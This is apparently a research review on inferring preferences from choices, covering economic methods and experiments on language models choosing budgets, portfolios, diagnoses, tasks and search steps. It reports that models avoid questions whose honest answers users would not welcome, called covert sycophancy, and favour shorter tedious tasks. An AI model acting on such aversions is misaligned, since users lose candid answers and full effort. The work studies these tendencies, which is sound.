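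Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

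Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every grid. That assumption does not rule out the minimiser, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward on some of the grids or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the biased agent.

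Each method's score is the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward that method inferred. The table shows each method's average score over 12 kinds of agent, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
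| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one (two versions) | 85.0% and 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption (two versions) | −3.9% and 2.6% |

Learning the agent's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an extra assumption about the agent. Without one, the learned models predicted behaviour well, but the inferred rewards were useless. When the agent was optimal, for example, one version without such an assumption predicted 72.4% of its moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the better of the two versions that started from an optimal planner.

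Neural networks also plan imprecisely, which lost a lot of reward. With an optimal agent, an exact planner that assumed optimality recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86% and 89%. But when the optimal agent's choices were noisy, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%. All the agents were simulated, so these results don't show how well the method would work on people.

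A bias can even make a reward easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them from its move. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it values more.

### What recent work can recover

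Some recent studies assume either the reward or the decision process in order to infer the other. As Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that players want to win, and used the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. The assumption about the reward is very plausible here, but few agents have goals as clear as a tennis player's.

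Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that leaving is worth zero, which let them separate the pleasure of the current episode from the hope of better ones. According to Rawat and Rust, a model estimated on one group of readers accurately predicted another group's behaviour in a field experiment. This is good evidence that the model predicts well but weaker evidence that its rewards are right, because different rewards can sometimes give the same predictions even in new circumstances.

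Other researchers aim to recover less than the full reward. Rawat and Rust cite 2026 work by van der Laan and colleagues showing that observers can answer some questions about how an agent would act if circumstances changed without knowing its exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true one. Even this is sometimes impossible when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies, and the method still assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, whose planners are hardest to guess.

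### Ranking only what no history reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank an agent's options without guessing at its goals or its planner. They rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. An ancillary condition is a circumstance that might affect the choice but that the observer doesn't treat as part of the options, such as which option is the default. The agent's history can also be an ancillary condition.

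Suppose an agent chooses A over B after one history and B over A after another, but never chooses C when A or B is available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks A and B above C but leaves them unranked relative to each other. This ranking is incomplete because the observer declines to rank A and B when the choices conflict, though the agent may have a definite preference between them after each history.

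The resulting ranking never contains a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the agent could not choose any of them from a menu of all three, because the menu would include an option that always beats it, yet the agent has to choose something. This argument requires knowing what the agent would choose from the full menu, so an observer who sees only choices between pairs could still find a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule that respects all the agent's choices ranks more options than theirs.

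An observer could try to avoid the conflict between A and B by treating "A after the first history" and "A after the second history" as different options. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if we include every circumstance in an option's description, each option is available only once and we learn almost nothing from choices. Rewards over whole histories have the same problem.

One suggested test is whether a circumstance would still matter in the same way if someone else made the choice. Half-written code in a folder makes it easier to continue with the same approach no matter who decides, so it belongs in the description of the options. A note that the agent chose this approach yesterday is mainly about who is choosing, so an observer might treat it as an ancillary condition. Some cases will be harder to classify, such as a note that also explains why the approach is good.

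Bernheim and Rangel's approach is so cautious that it may rank very few options. Two options are unranked if even one history in a thousand reverses the choice between them. The agent that always repeats its last action would choose any option it had just chosen, so all its options would be unranked. The ranking could not be used to advise Maria, who plans on Monday to save but on Friday wants to spend, about whether to lock her money away. Language models choose partly at random, so a single stray choice of C would remove it from the bottom of the ranking. An observer could ignore rare choices, but would have to decide how rare a choice must be to be ignored.

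The rule also assumes that choices are a good guide to what is good for the agent. If the agent were Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect minimiser, the ranking would be reversed.

Bernheim and Rangel allow observers to exclude some choices, such as those made when the agent was confused or manipulated, and this can restore a ranking between A and B. But the observer needs a reason to exclude one history rather than the other, and can't get that reason from the choices alone.

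## Language models choosing between budgets and between tasks

Researchers who test language models can mostly avoid the problem of conflicting histories by giving the model almost no history. They put two options in a prompt, record the answer and start afresh with the next pair. Some have models choose between budgets, lotteries or diagnoses, as economists do with people. Others have models choose between tasks and then do the one they pick.

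### Splitting 100 points

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and gave it 25 rounds in which to split 100 points between two goods at changing prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and checked whether each set of 25 answers satisfied GARP, the no-cycles condition.

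GPT had no violations in 95 of the 100 runs with risky assets, and in 89, 81 and 92 runs of the other three versions. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random failed it.

Chen and colleagues used an index that Afriat proposed in 1972 to compare how close inconsistent choices were to being consistent. Under this index, a rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The score is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The agent that bought (2,4) and then (4,2) at the start of this report scores 0.8, because each time it spent 10 and rejected a bundle that cost 8.

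| Average score | Risk | Time | Self and stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices worded differently | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, choosing from 11 listed splits | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The original prompts stated how much one point would buy. The reworded prompts stated how many points it took to buy one unit, without changing the budgets. People also became less consistent after some of these changes, but GPT's scores fell further.

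The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the original answers suggest why. They estimated two parameters, the weight on one of the goods and the willingness to substitute one good for the other. For people, these varied a lot between the four versions. For GPT, both were close to 0.5 every time. An agent with exactly those values maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. If a point buys M units of the first good or N units of the second, its best split puts a points on the first and b on the second so that

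a/b = M/N.

The model divides the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.2, it splits the points 80 and 20, as one of the paper's sample replies does.

A model that followed this rule would pass GARP perfectly, and an observer would infer that it likes variety in food and cares somewhat about strangers. But the model would be applying the same rule to tomatoes as to strangers, and the rule depends on how the prompt presents the prices. The rule can't fully explain GPT's choices, because GPT didn't simply reverse its splits when the wording changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT may have defaulted to the middle of the range when the format was unfamiliar.

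They sent the 25 rounds "continuously, without interruption". This suggests a single conversation, although the paper doesn't say that earlier answers stayed in the context. If those answers did, GPT could have copied its method from the first round, and some of its consistency would come from its history. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same two questions would apply to a high GARP score for a newer model.

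### When the choice is a single token

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (how widely the return varies). Each model had to answer with one letter, which is a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). Under this restriction, the logit model used for shoppers describes the language models' choices exactly.

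At each step, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score uᵢ, and the software picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Economists get this formula for shoppers by assuming that the random part of utility follows an extreme value distribution. For a language model, nobody has to assume it, because the program draws tokens this way.

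The two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose we add noise τεᵢ to each score, with ε drawn from that distribution, and take the token with the highest total. Token i wins if every other εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Multiplying the probabilities of these events, averaging over εᵢ and substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ),

and 1/K is the formula above. With open-weight models, researchers can also read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

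However, the proof holds for every token a model writes, including a comma. It describes how randomness enters the choice but doesn't show whether the scores measure how good the portfolios are. The paper therefore runs six checks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Check | Requirement | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
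| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to win | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs don't form a circle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | The preference passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

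The models get the economics right but also respond to things that should make no difference, such as the position of an option. Their reflexivity scores are low because some models nearly always pick the same letter when both options are the same portfolio. That is harmless in itself, but position also affects choices between different portfolios that are close in value. The researchers showed pairs in both orders to the seven open-weight models and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs with one clearly better portfolio, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally good.

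To measure attitudes to risk, the paper assumes that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is worth μ − β(μ² + σ²), where a positive β means aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. They are worth 5.6 and 8.8 at Qwen's β, so Qwen should usually choose the riskier one, but 4.4 and 0.1 at Ministral's, so Ministral should usually choose the safer one.

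These differences between models depend heavily on one prompt. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a more compact layout, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, slightly more than the widest gap between any two models in the main experiment. Ministral's fell to 0.0043, which moved it from most cautious to the middle of the group. Gemma 4 31B's estimate hardly changed, so it may well have a stable attitude to risk in this task, but it would be hard to say that of Llama.

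Each query ran in an isolated session, so no earlier choice could affect it. When the researchers let four small models reason before answering, the position effect grew in three of them, and in the fourth it reversed and became larger. They suggest that reasoning may introduce new path dependence within a reply, since the final letter then depends on text the model has just written.

### Adding beliefs

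The portfolio prompts include the odds, so the models have little room to disagree about the facts. A model that diagnoses patients has to form its own beliefs, so the observer faces the same difficulty as with the two diners who both went to Bella Napoli.

Suppose a model diagnoses an illness when it could have ruled the illness out. If it thinks the patient is ill with probability p, its choice makes sense when

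(cost of a missed illness) / (cost of a false alarm) ≥ (1 − p)/p.

If the model diagnoses illness when p is 0.2, it must weight a missed illness at least four times as heavily as a false alarm, but when p is 0.6, it could make the same diagnosis while weighting a missed illness only two thirds as heavily.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models separately how probable an illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit model to find the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants.

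The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. The fitted costs described their decisions much better than the costs the models said they used. All the models also struggled to adopt different costs when told to, so a doctor who tells a model to treat missed illnesses as ten times worse than false alarms can't assume that its decisions will reflect that ratio.

The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. If the model acts on a different probability, the estimated costs will be wrong. Yamin and colleagues tried asking for the probability in other ways and adding noise to the answers, and report that neither changed the results significantly.

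### Choosing a job and then doing it

These models' choices were hypothetical, since nobody invested any money or treated a patient. Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models from ten developers carry out the tasks they picked. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started work.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In the third, it chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. They cut off the professional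 work after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models beforehand.

For the questions and the professional work, they estimated a score s for each option with a Bradley–Terry model, the method behind chess ratings:

log-odds of choosing the first option = s₁ − s₂ + α.

Here α is the advantage of being presented first. Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two tasks it liked equally 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions but the first of two jobs. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller position effects on average, unlike the small models that chose portfolios.

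Estimating α removes the average position effect but not its variation between pairs, and in the portfolio study the effect varied with the options. Because Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, the remaining position effect should mostly add noise and is unlikely to favour one kind of work.

In the first experiment, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed equally long answers. The difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between this difference and a general index of capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason and 0.58 among nine that don't reason, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

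Tedium is one explanation, but a preference for avoiding mistakes is another, because the tedious tasks all had right and wrong answers and the creative ones didn't. That preference would give a model a reason to convert 20 temperatures instead of 40, but not to write fewer metaphors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering long tasks that are dull but hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list.

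The strongest preferences appeared in the second experiment. Wang and colleagues had the models label each question on 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. When a model labeled a question as one where the user would probably not welcome an honest answer, the question's rating was 310 points lower on the chess scale. The model would choose it over an otherwise equal question about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed this strong aversion. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such questions doesn't have to either flatter or disappoint the user.

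Other explanations are possible, since a question with an unwelcome answer may also be sad or hard to answer well. The models also disagreed about which questions had the feature. It is unclear how often this aversion would affect users, since most ask one question at a time and don't let the model choose another. It could matter more when an agent decides which parts of a report to write.

The models mostly agreed about which types of question they preferred. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. They agreed less about professional work, although scientific and technical jobs tended to rank highest and real estate near the bottom.

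These choices are more informative than answers to hypothetical questions because the model has to do the work it picks. The comparison with paid experiments on people is loose, though, because a person who picks the longer task gives up time, while nobody knows whether producing more tokens makes a model worse off. The format also forces an agent that has no preference between two jobs to pick one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that relying on forced choices between two options makes it hard to isolate a model's genuine preferences.

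Anthropic has offered models similar choices. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cards (reports published with new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos describe preferences between tasks that differ in harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Those results cover few kinds of difference between tasks. They also cover only Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether a preference is unique to Claude.

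### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. These are stated preferences, because the models' choices did not bring about the outcomes. A utility function fitted the answers well, and larger models chose more coherently. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices between questions, where more capable models less often had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

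Fewer circles needn't mean a more coherent ranking, though. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, but picks the one it ranks higher with probability q each time, independently. If we test each pair once, we see a circle with probability

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

The chance of a circle is 25% for a model that picks at random, 16% if q is 0.8 and about 5% if q is 0.95. The ranking is coherent in the last two cases, and only the strength of the preference differs. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also have stronger preferences, which could explain some or all of why they produce fewer circles.

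Position effects also produce circles. A model that always takes the first option will form a circle a quarter of the time when the order is random. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the largest position effects, the trend weakened somewhat for questions and mostly disappeared for professional work. They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but a circle caused by position disappears when we average over both orders, so it is poor evidence that the model has no ranking.

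*Incoherent Values?* tested coherence with smaller differences between options. The researchers, from the MINT lab, took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through being happy for ten minutes, to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. The researchers checked the ladders with another model and kept 100.

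Models chose the better of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. A harder test compared each of the seven rungs with something unrelated, such as saving an alligator from death. As the happiness gets more intense, a model should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator. The researchers made 20 comparisons for each rung, half with each option first. A model passed only if its chance of choosing the rung never fell from one rung to the next one up. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time.

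| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the middle one both times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result of any model, 80.1%.

The test is stricter than a test for circular preferences. If a model picks one rung over the alligator 90% of the time and the next rung 80% of the time, it fails, even though it prefers both rungs to the alligator. For its preferences to be circular, the chance of picking the rung would have to drop from above 50% to below it. So the 59.5% doesn't mean that models had circular preferences in the other 40.5% of cases. Sampling noise is probably a minor problem, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give almost the same answer each time. Most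 of the dips are more likely reactions to the wording of a rung.

The disagreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Models choose consistently when one option is much better, as they did with the clearly better portfolios. When options are close or hard to compare, their order and wording often determine the choice. More capable models may have fewer close calls. If so, they would look more coherent on random pairs without doing better on a test made up of small improvements.

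### What a fresh context leaves out

Most of these experiments prevented earlier choices from affecting later ones.

| Study | Options | Could the model see its earlier choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Splits of 100 points | Probably, but the paper doesn't say so outright |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Portfolios | No, each query had its own session |
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnoses | Apparently not: one case per prompt, and a separate context for the probability |
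| Wang and colleagues | Questions and tasks | No, each trial was one self-contained prompt |
| *Incoherent Values?* | Described outcomes | No, each trial was a separate call |

Presenting each choice in a separate context is the right design for learning which preferences a model has from its training. If the model picks the same kind of task in a hundred separate contexts, it can't be because it did that task last time. Similar data on shoppers would be useful to economists.

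However, the result only describes the model at the start of a session. In the notation c(A,h), these studies vary the options A and leave the history h empty, so they give no information about any other h. A model might prefer troubleshooting to ethical questions in every fresh context but choose differently after an hour of troubleshooting. The limitation is obvious for tedium, because a dull task gets worse for people with repetition, and Wang and colleagues measured each model's reaction to a list when it had done no others.

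Having its past choices in context could also make a model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a model has no preference between three tasks and picks at random. If each choice is made in a fresh context, its choices will form a circle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time. If the choices are all made in one conversation, a model that has taken A over B and B over C may take A over C to stay consistent. That conversation would then show a perfect ranking, but the next one could show the opposite ranking. Gemma might well do this, since it kept its answers about latitudes far more often when they were in its context.

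*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* proposes a follow-up that would compare the two settings directly and show how large these effects are. In the original study, models picked the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. The follow-up would ask for the choice and the price in the same session, with half the sessions in each order. If the reversal disappeared, the model would probably be adjusting its second answer to fit the first. If it remained, seeing an earlier choice would not be enough to make the model consistent.

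Researchers could do the same for work by randomly assigning a model a first job, letting it finish, and then offering it one of the pairs that Wang and colleagues used. Any difference from the fresh-context result would be an effect of the first job.

### Are trained dispositions preferences or habits?

A trained model's choices partly reflect what its developers rewarded. One could call the result a preference or a habit of answering in a certain way.

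If a preference is a disposition to choose, then one produced by training counts just as a taste acquired through upbringing does. Training can produce dispositions that look like a stable utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, with β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios it had not seen in training, the model's choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. It had therefore learned more than a list of answers, though all the tests used the same kind of question.

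Models' internal activity also provides some evidence that their choices reflect more than a habit tied to one wording. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B that predicts which task the model will choose. This direction tracks the model's preferences as they shift across a range of prompts and situations.

A language model's choices may reflect habit, because it continues text and some continuations are more likely than others. Wang and colleagues gave the models free time to write about anything, and 84% of the essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. They then wrote questions that such essays would answer, and nearly every model preferred these to all kinds of real questions. They call this seeking leisure, but a model that tends to produce contemplative essays might pick a question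 simply because it leads to text the model was likely to write anyway.

If models wanted these outcomes, they should also work to get them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. Shen et al. (2025) found that the values measured by current probing methods correlate only weakly with the actions models prefer.

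Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent, because developers have no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work or real estate. That argument is weak without access to the training data, since training can have unintended effects. They also had no base models for comparison, meaning models not yet trained to act as assistants. The MINT lab found that the base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of its ladders, while the assistant version passed at least 70.7%. This suggests that later training produces much of the coherence, though the test covered only one family of models, and a base model may simply be bad at answering this kind of question.

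We can test whether a disposition is a preference for an outcome by changing the wording while keeping the outcomes the same, and then changing the outcomes while keeping the wording similar. If it is, the model's choices should stay the same in the first test and respond to the new outcomes in the second. GPT-3.5's way of splitting points changed with the wording, so it was closer to a habit. The models' choice of clearly better portfolios passed both tests. Aversion to unwelcome truths appeared across many differently worded questions, which supports calling it a preference, but nobody has yet varied only how the asker would take the answer.

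A habit learned in training differs from the habits of shoppers and smokers because the model's weights stay the same throughout a session. Like a household's lasting taste for Del Monte, such a habit can make a model choose the same task again and again without any of those choices affecting the next.

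## Search agents that continue along a dead end

A search agent answers a question by running searches and reading some of the pages they return. After each search it decides whether to follow up the results or look elsewhere, normally with all its earlier searches in its context. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, noticed that their agents often kept opening pages after a search that had plainly failed.

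The agent may continue because it is attached to a path it has already started on, or because it thinks the answer is close. People show something like this attachment. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of the money or effort one has already put into it, and escalation of commitment is the tendency to put still more into a failing project that one chose oneself. Two experiments from 2026 investigate which explanation is right for agents by editing the agent's history while keeping the question and the documents the same.

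### The same results, with and without a search call

Zhang and colleagues use the term "inertia bias" for a model's tendency to judge the results of an action less objectively when the action is its own. They built a test for it called IBIS (Inertia Bias in Information Seeking).

The model Qwen3-max wrote 1,016 factual questions with accompanying search queries, and 712 passed a quality check by three other models. The researchers ran those queries through Google. Three people then judged from the titles and snippets whether the right next step was to search again, open a page or answer immediately. The test uses only the cases on which all three agreed. Searching again was right in 245 of them, because the results were clearly irrelevant, and opening a page was right in 209.

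Each model was given every case in two versions. In one, the conversation showed the model calling the search tool and getting the results. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material, with no search call. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Model | Searches again when right: own call | Searches again when right: outside material | Opens a page when right: own call | Opens a page when right: outside material |
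|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1% | 41.2% | 97.6% | 96.7% |

All six models rejected bad results more often when the results came from outside. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of about 15 to 30% for almost all models. The improvements for individual models range from 14 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 39 for GPT-4.1.

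The researchers also checked whether some feature of the results explained the gap. Among the cases in the group of 245 that a model got right in only one version, it was right 91.9% of the time in the version where the results came from outside. They then tried to predict which cases would change, and in which direction, from 18 surface features such as the number of results and how many words they shared with the query. The predictions were no better than guessing, so the gap probably doesn't come from one peculiar kind of results page. But the check can't show what about the search call changed the decision, because the results were identical in both versions.

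The last two columns of the table give a clue. Models with a search call in their history also opened pages more often when that was the right thing to do, so the call may only have made them readier to open something. We can check this with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, whatever their general readiness to say yes. It converts two rates to z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve, and takes the difference:

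d′ = z(rate of opening pages when right) − z(rate of opening pages when wrong).

If we count every failure to search again as opening a page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's d′ is 1.98 + 0.42 = 2.40 with the search call and 1.28 + 1.14 = 2.42 without it. Claude therefore told good results from bad about equally well in both cases, but was more willing to open a page when it seemed to have run the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's d′ is 1.59 with the call and 2.09 without it, so it does seem to have been worse at telling good results from bad with the call. "Less objective" therefore describes Gemini better than Claude.

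The way the results are presented also affects how often the models search again. In a third version, the models judged the results through a separate filter that gave them the question, the query and the results but none of their history. GPT-4o correctly searched again 72% of the time in this version, compared with 25% when the same results came as outside material. Claude did so 76% of the time with the filter and 87% with outside material. Neither version contained a search call by the model, so ownership can't explain these differences. Part of the gap in the table may also have causes other than ownership.

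Zhang and colleagues also read the logs of an agent that used GPT-4.1 to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They judged that in 24.0% of its searches the agent followed a wrong path because it failed to recognise irrelevant results. That suggests the problem is common, but we can't tell from the logs whether the agent would have rejected the same results in a fresh context. Adding the filter to an agent that used GPT-4o raised its GAIA score from 59.4% to 61.8%, a difference of four questions out of 165.

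### Ten steps towards the wrong organisation

In IBIS, the model's history contains a single search. Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a longer history in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated 200 small fictional worlds, each with at most a few dozen short documents and a question that takes four of those documents to answer.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct chain of documents leads from the Trials to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, who was also the curator, and then to Cobalt Laboratories, which Hollman founded. Another chain leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, but never reaches the answer.

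An agent begins with one of three histories:

- no earlier steps
- ten neutral steps, which are searches for unrelated documents in the same world
- ten dead-end steps, which are searches along the chain that leads nowhere.

The researchers wrote these steps themselves and formatted them as the agent's own tool calls. The neutral record has the same structure as the dead-end record and is within 5% of its length. The agent then gets 12 tool calls of its own. It counts as having switched if at least one of its searches returns mostly documents from the right route.

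Comparing the dead-end history with no history would mix two effects, because the dead-end history also makes the context longer. The neutral history separates them. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent switches. If we subtract p(neutral) and add it back, the total loss of switching splits into two parts:

p(none) − p(dead end) = [p(none) − p(neutral)] + [p(neutral) − p(dead end)].

The first part is the effect of ten extra steps that have nothing to do with either route. The second is the effect of changing what the steps are about while keeping their number and format the same. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral one and 23.5% with the dead end, so

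100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5)
76.5 = 13 + 63.5.

Added context accounts for 13 points of the loss, and dead-end content for 63.5.

| Model | No history | Neutral steps | Dead-end steps | Loss from dead-end content, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
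| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Qwen3-Next is clearly the exception. Seven other models show a statistically reliable effect, but they still switched in more than 80% of runs, and MiniMax M2.5 always switched. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety filter blocked the invented tool calls.

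The equation is always true, but it doesn't show that the second part is a sunk-cost effect. The neutral steps mention no candidate answers and no documents from either route, so they give the agent nothing to follow up, whereas the dead-end steps give it a lead. An agent could stay with that lead because it looks promising, without giving any weight to the work already done. Qwen3-Next's switching dropped a long way after only two dead-end steps, which fits this explanation better than one in which commitment builds with effort. To test it, researchers could show an agent the last document in the dead-end chain without the steps that led there. If the agent switched just as rarely, the lead alone would explain its behaviour.

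Agents that fail to switch don't always continue along the dead end, since an agent that reads the record and answers without another search also counts as not having switched. Qwen3-Next often stopped early in a variant of the experiment in which Xiao and Yu invented no history but rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end. It reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 runs, and switched in 24 of those. Those 25 runs may be unusual, since they are the ones in which the agent kept searching. Still, when Qwen3-Next seemed to continue along the dead end in the main experiment, it may often have settled for a wrong answer instead.

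### Whose search was it?

Xiao and Yu tested the effect of ownership separately. They summarized the dead-end record as text, with one line per step, and put the summary before the question. One version introduced the summary as the work "you have done so far", and the other as the notes of a previous assistant.

This change had no detectable effect in any of the ten models. For eight of them, the results rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the notes came from someone else, whereas attachment to its own work would have made it switch more often. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056, before any correction for testing ten models).

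This seems to contradict IBIS, where models did worse with results from their "own" search, but the two experiments changed different things. Xiao and Yu changed a few words in front of an otherwise identical summary. Zhang and colleagues removed the model's tool call from the conversation, which changed not only who seems to have searched but also the format and position of the results.

The two experiments also measured different outcomes. IBIS records a single decision, while Xiao and Yu's agents had 12 calls in which to change course. An agent that opened one useless page and then tried the right route would fail in IBIS but count as switching in the other experiment. Any effect of ownership may also have been hard to detect, because in six of the nine models the whole dead-end record reduced switching by less than 10 points when it appeared as tool calls.

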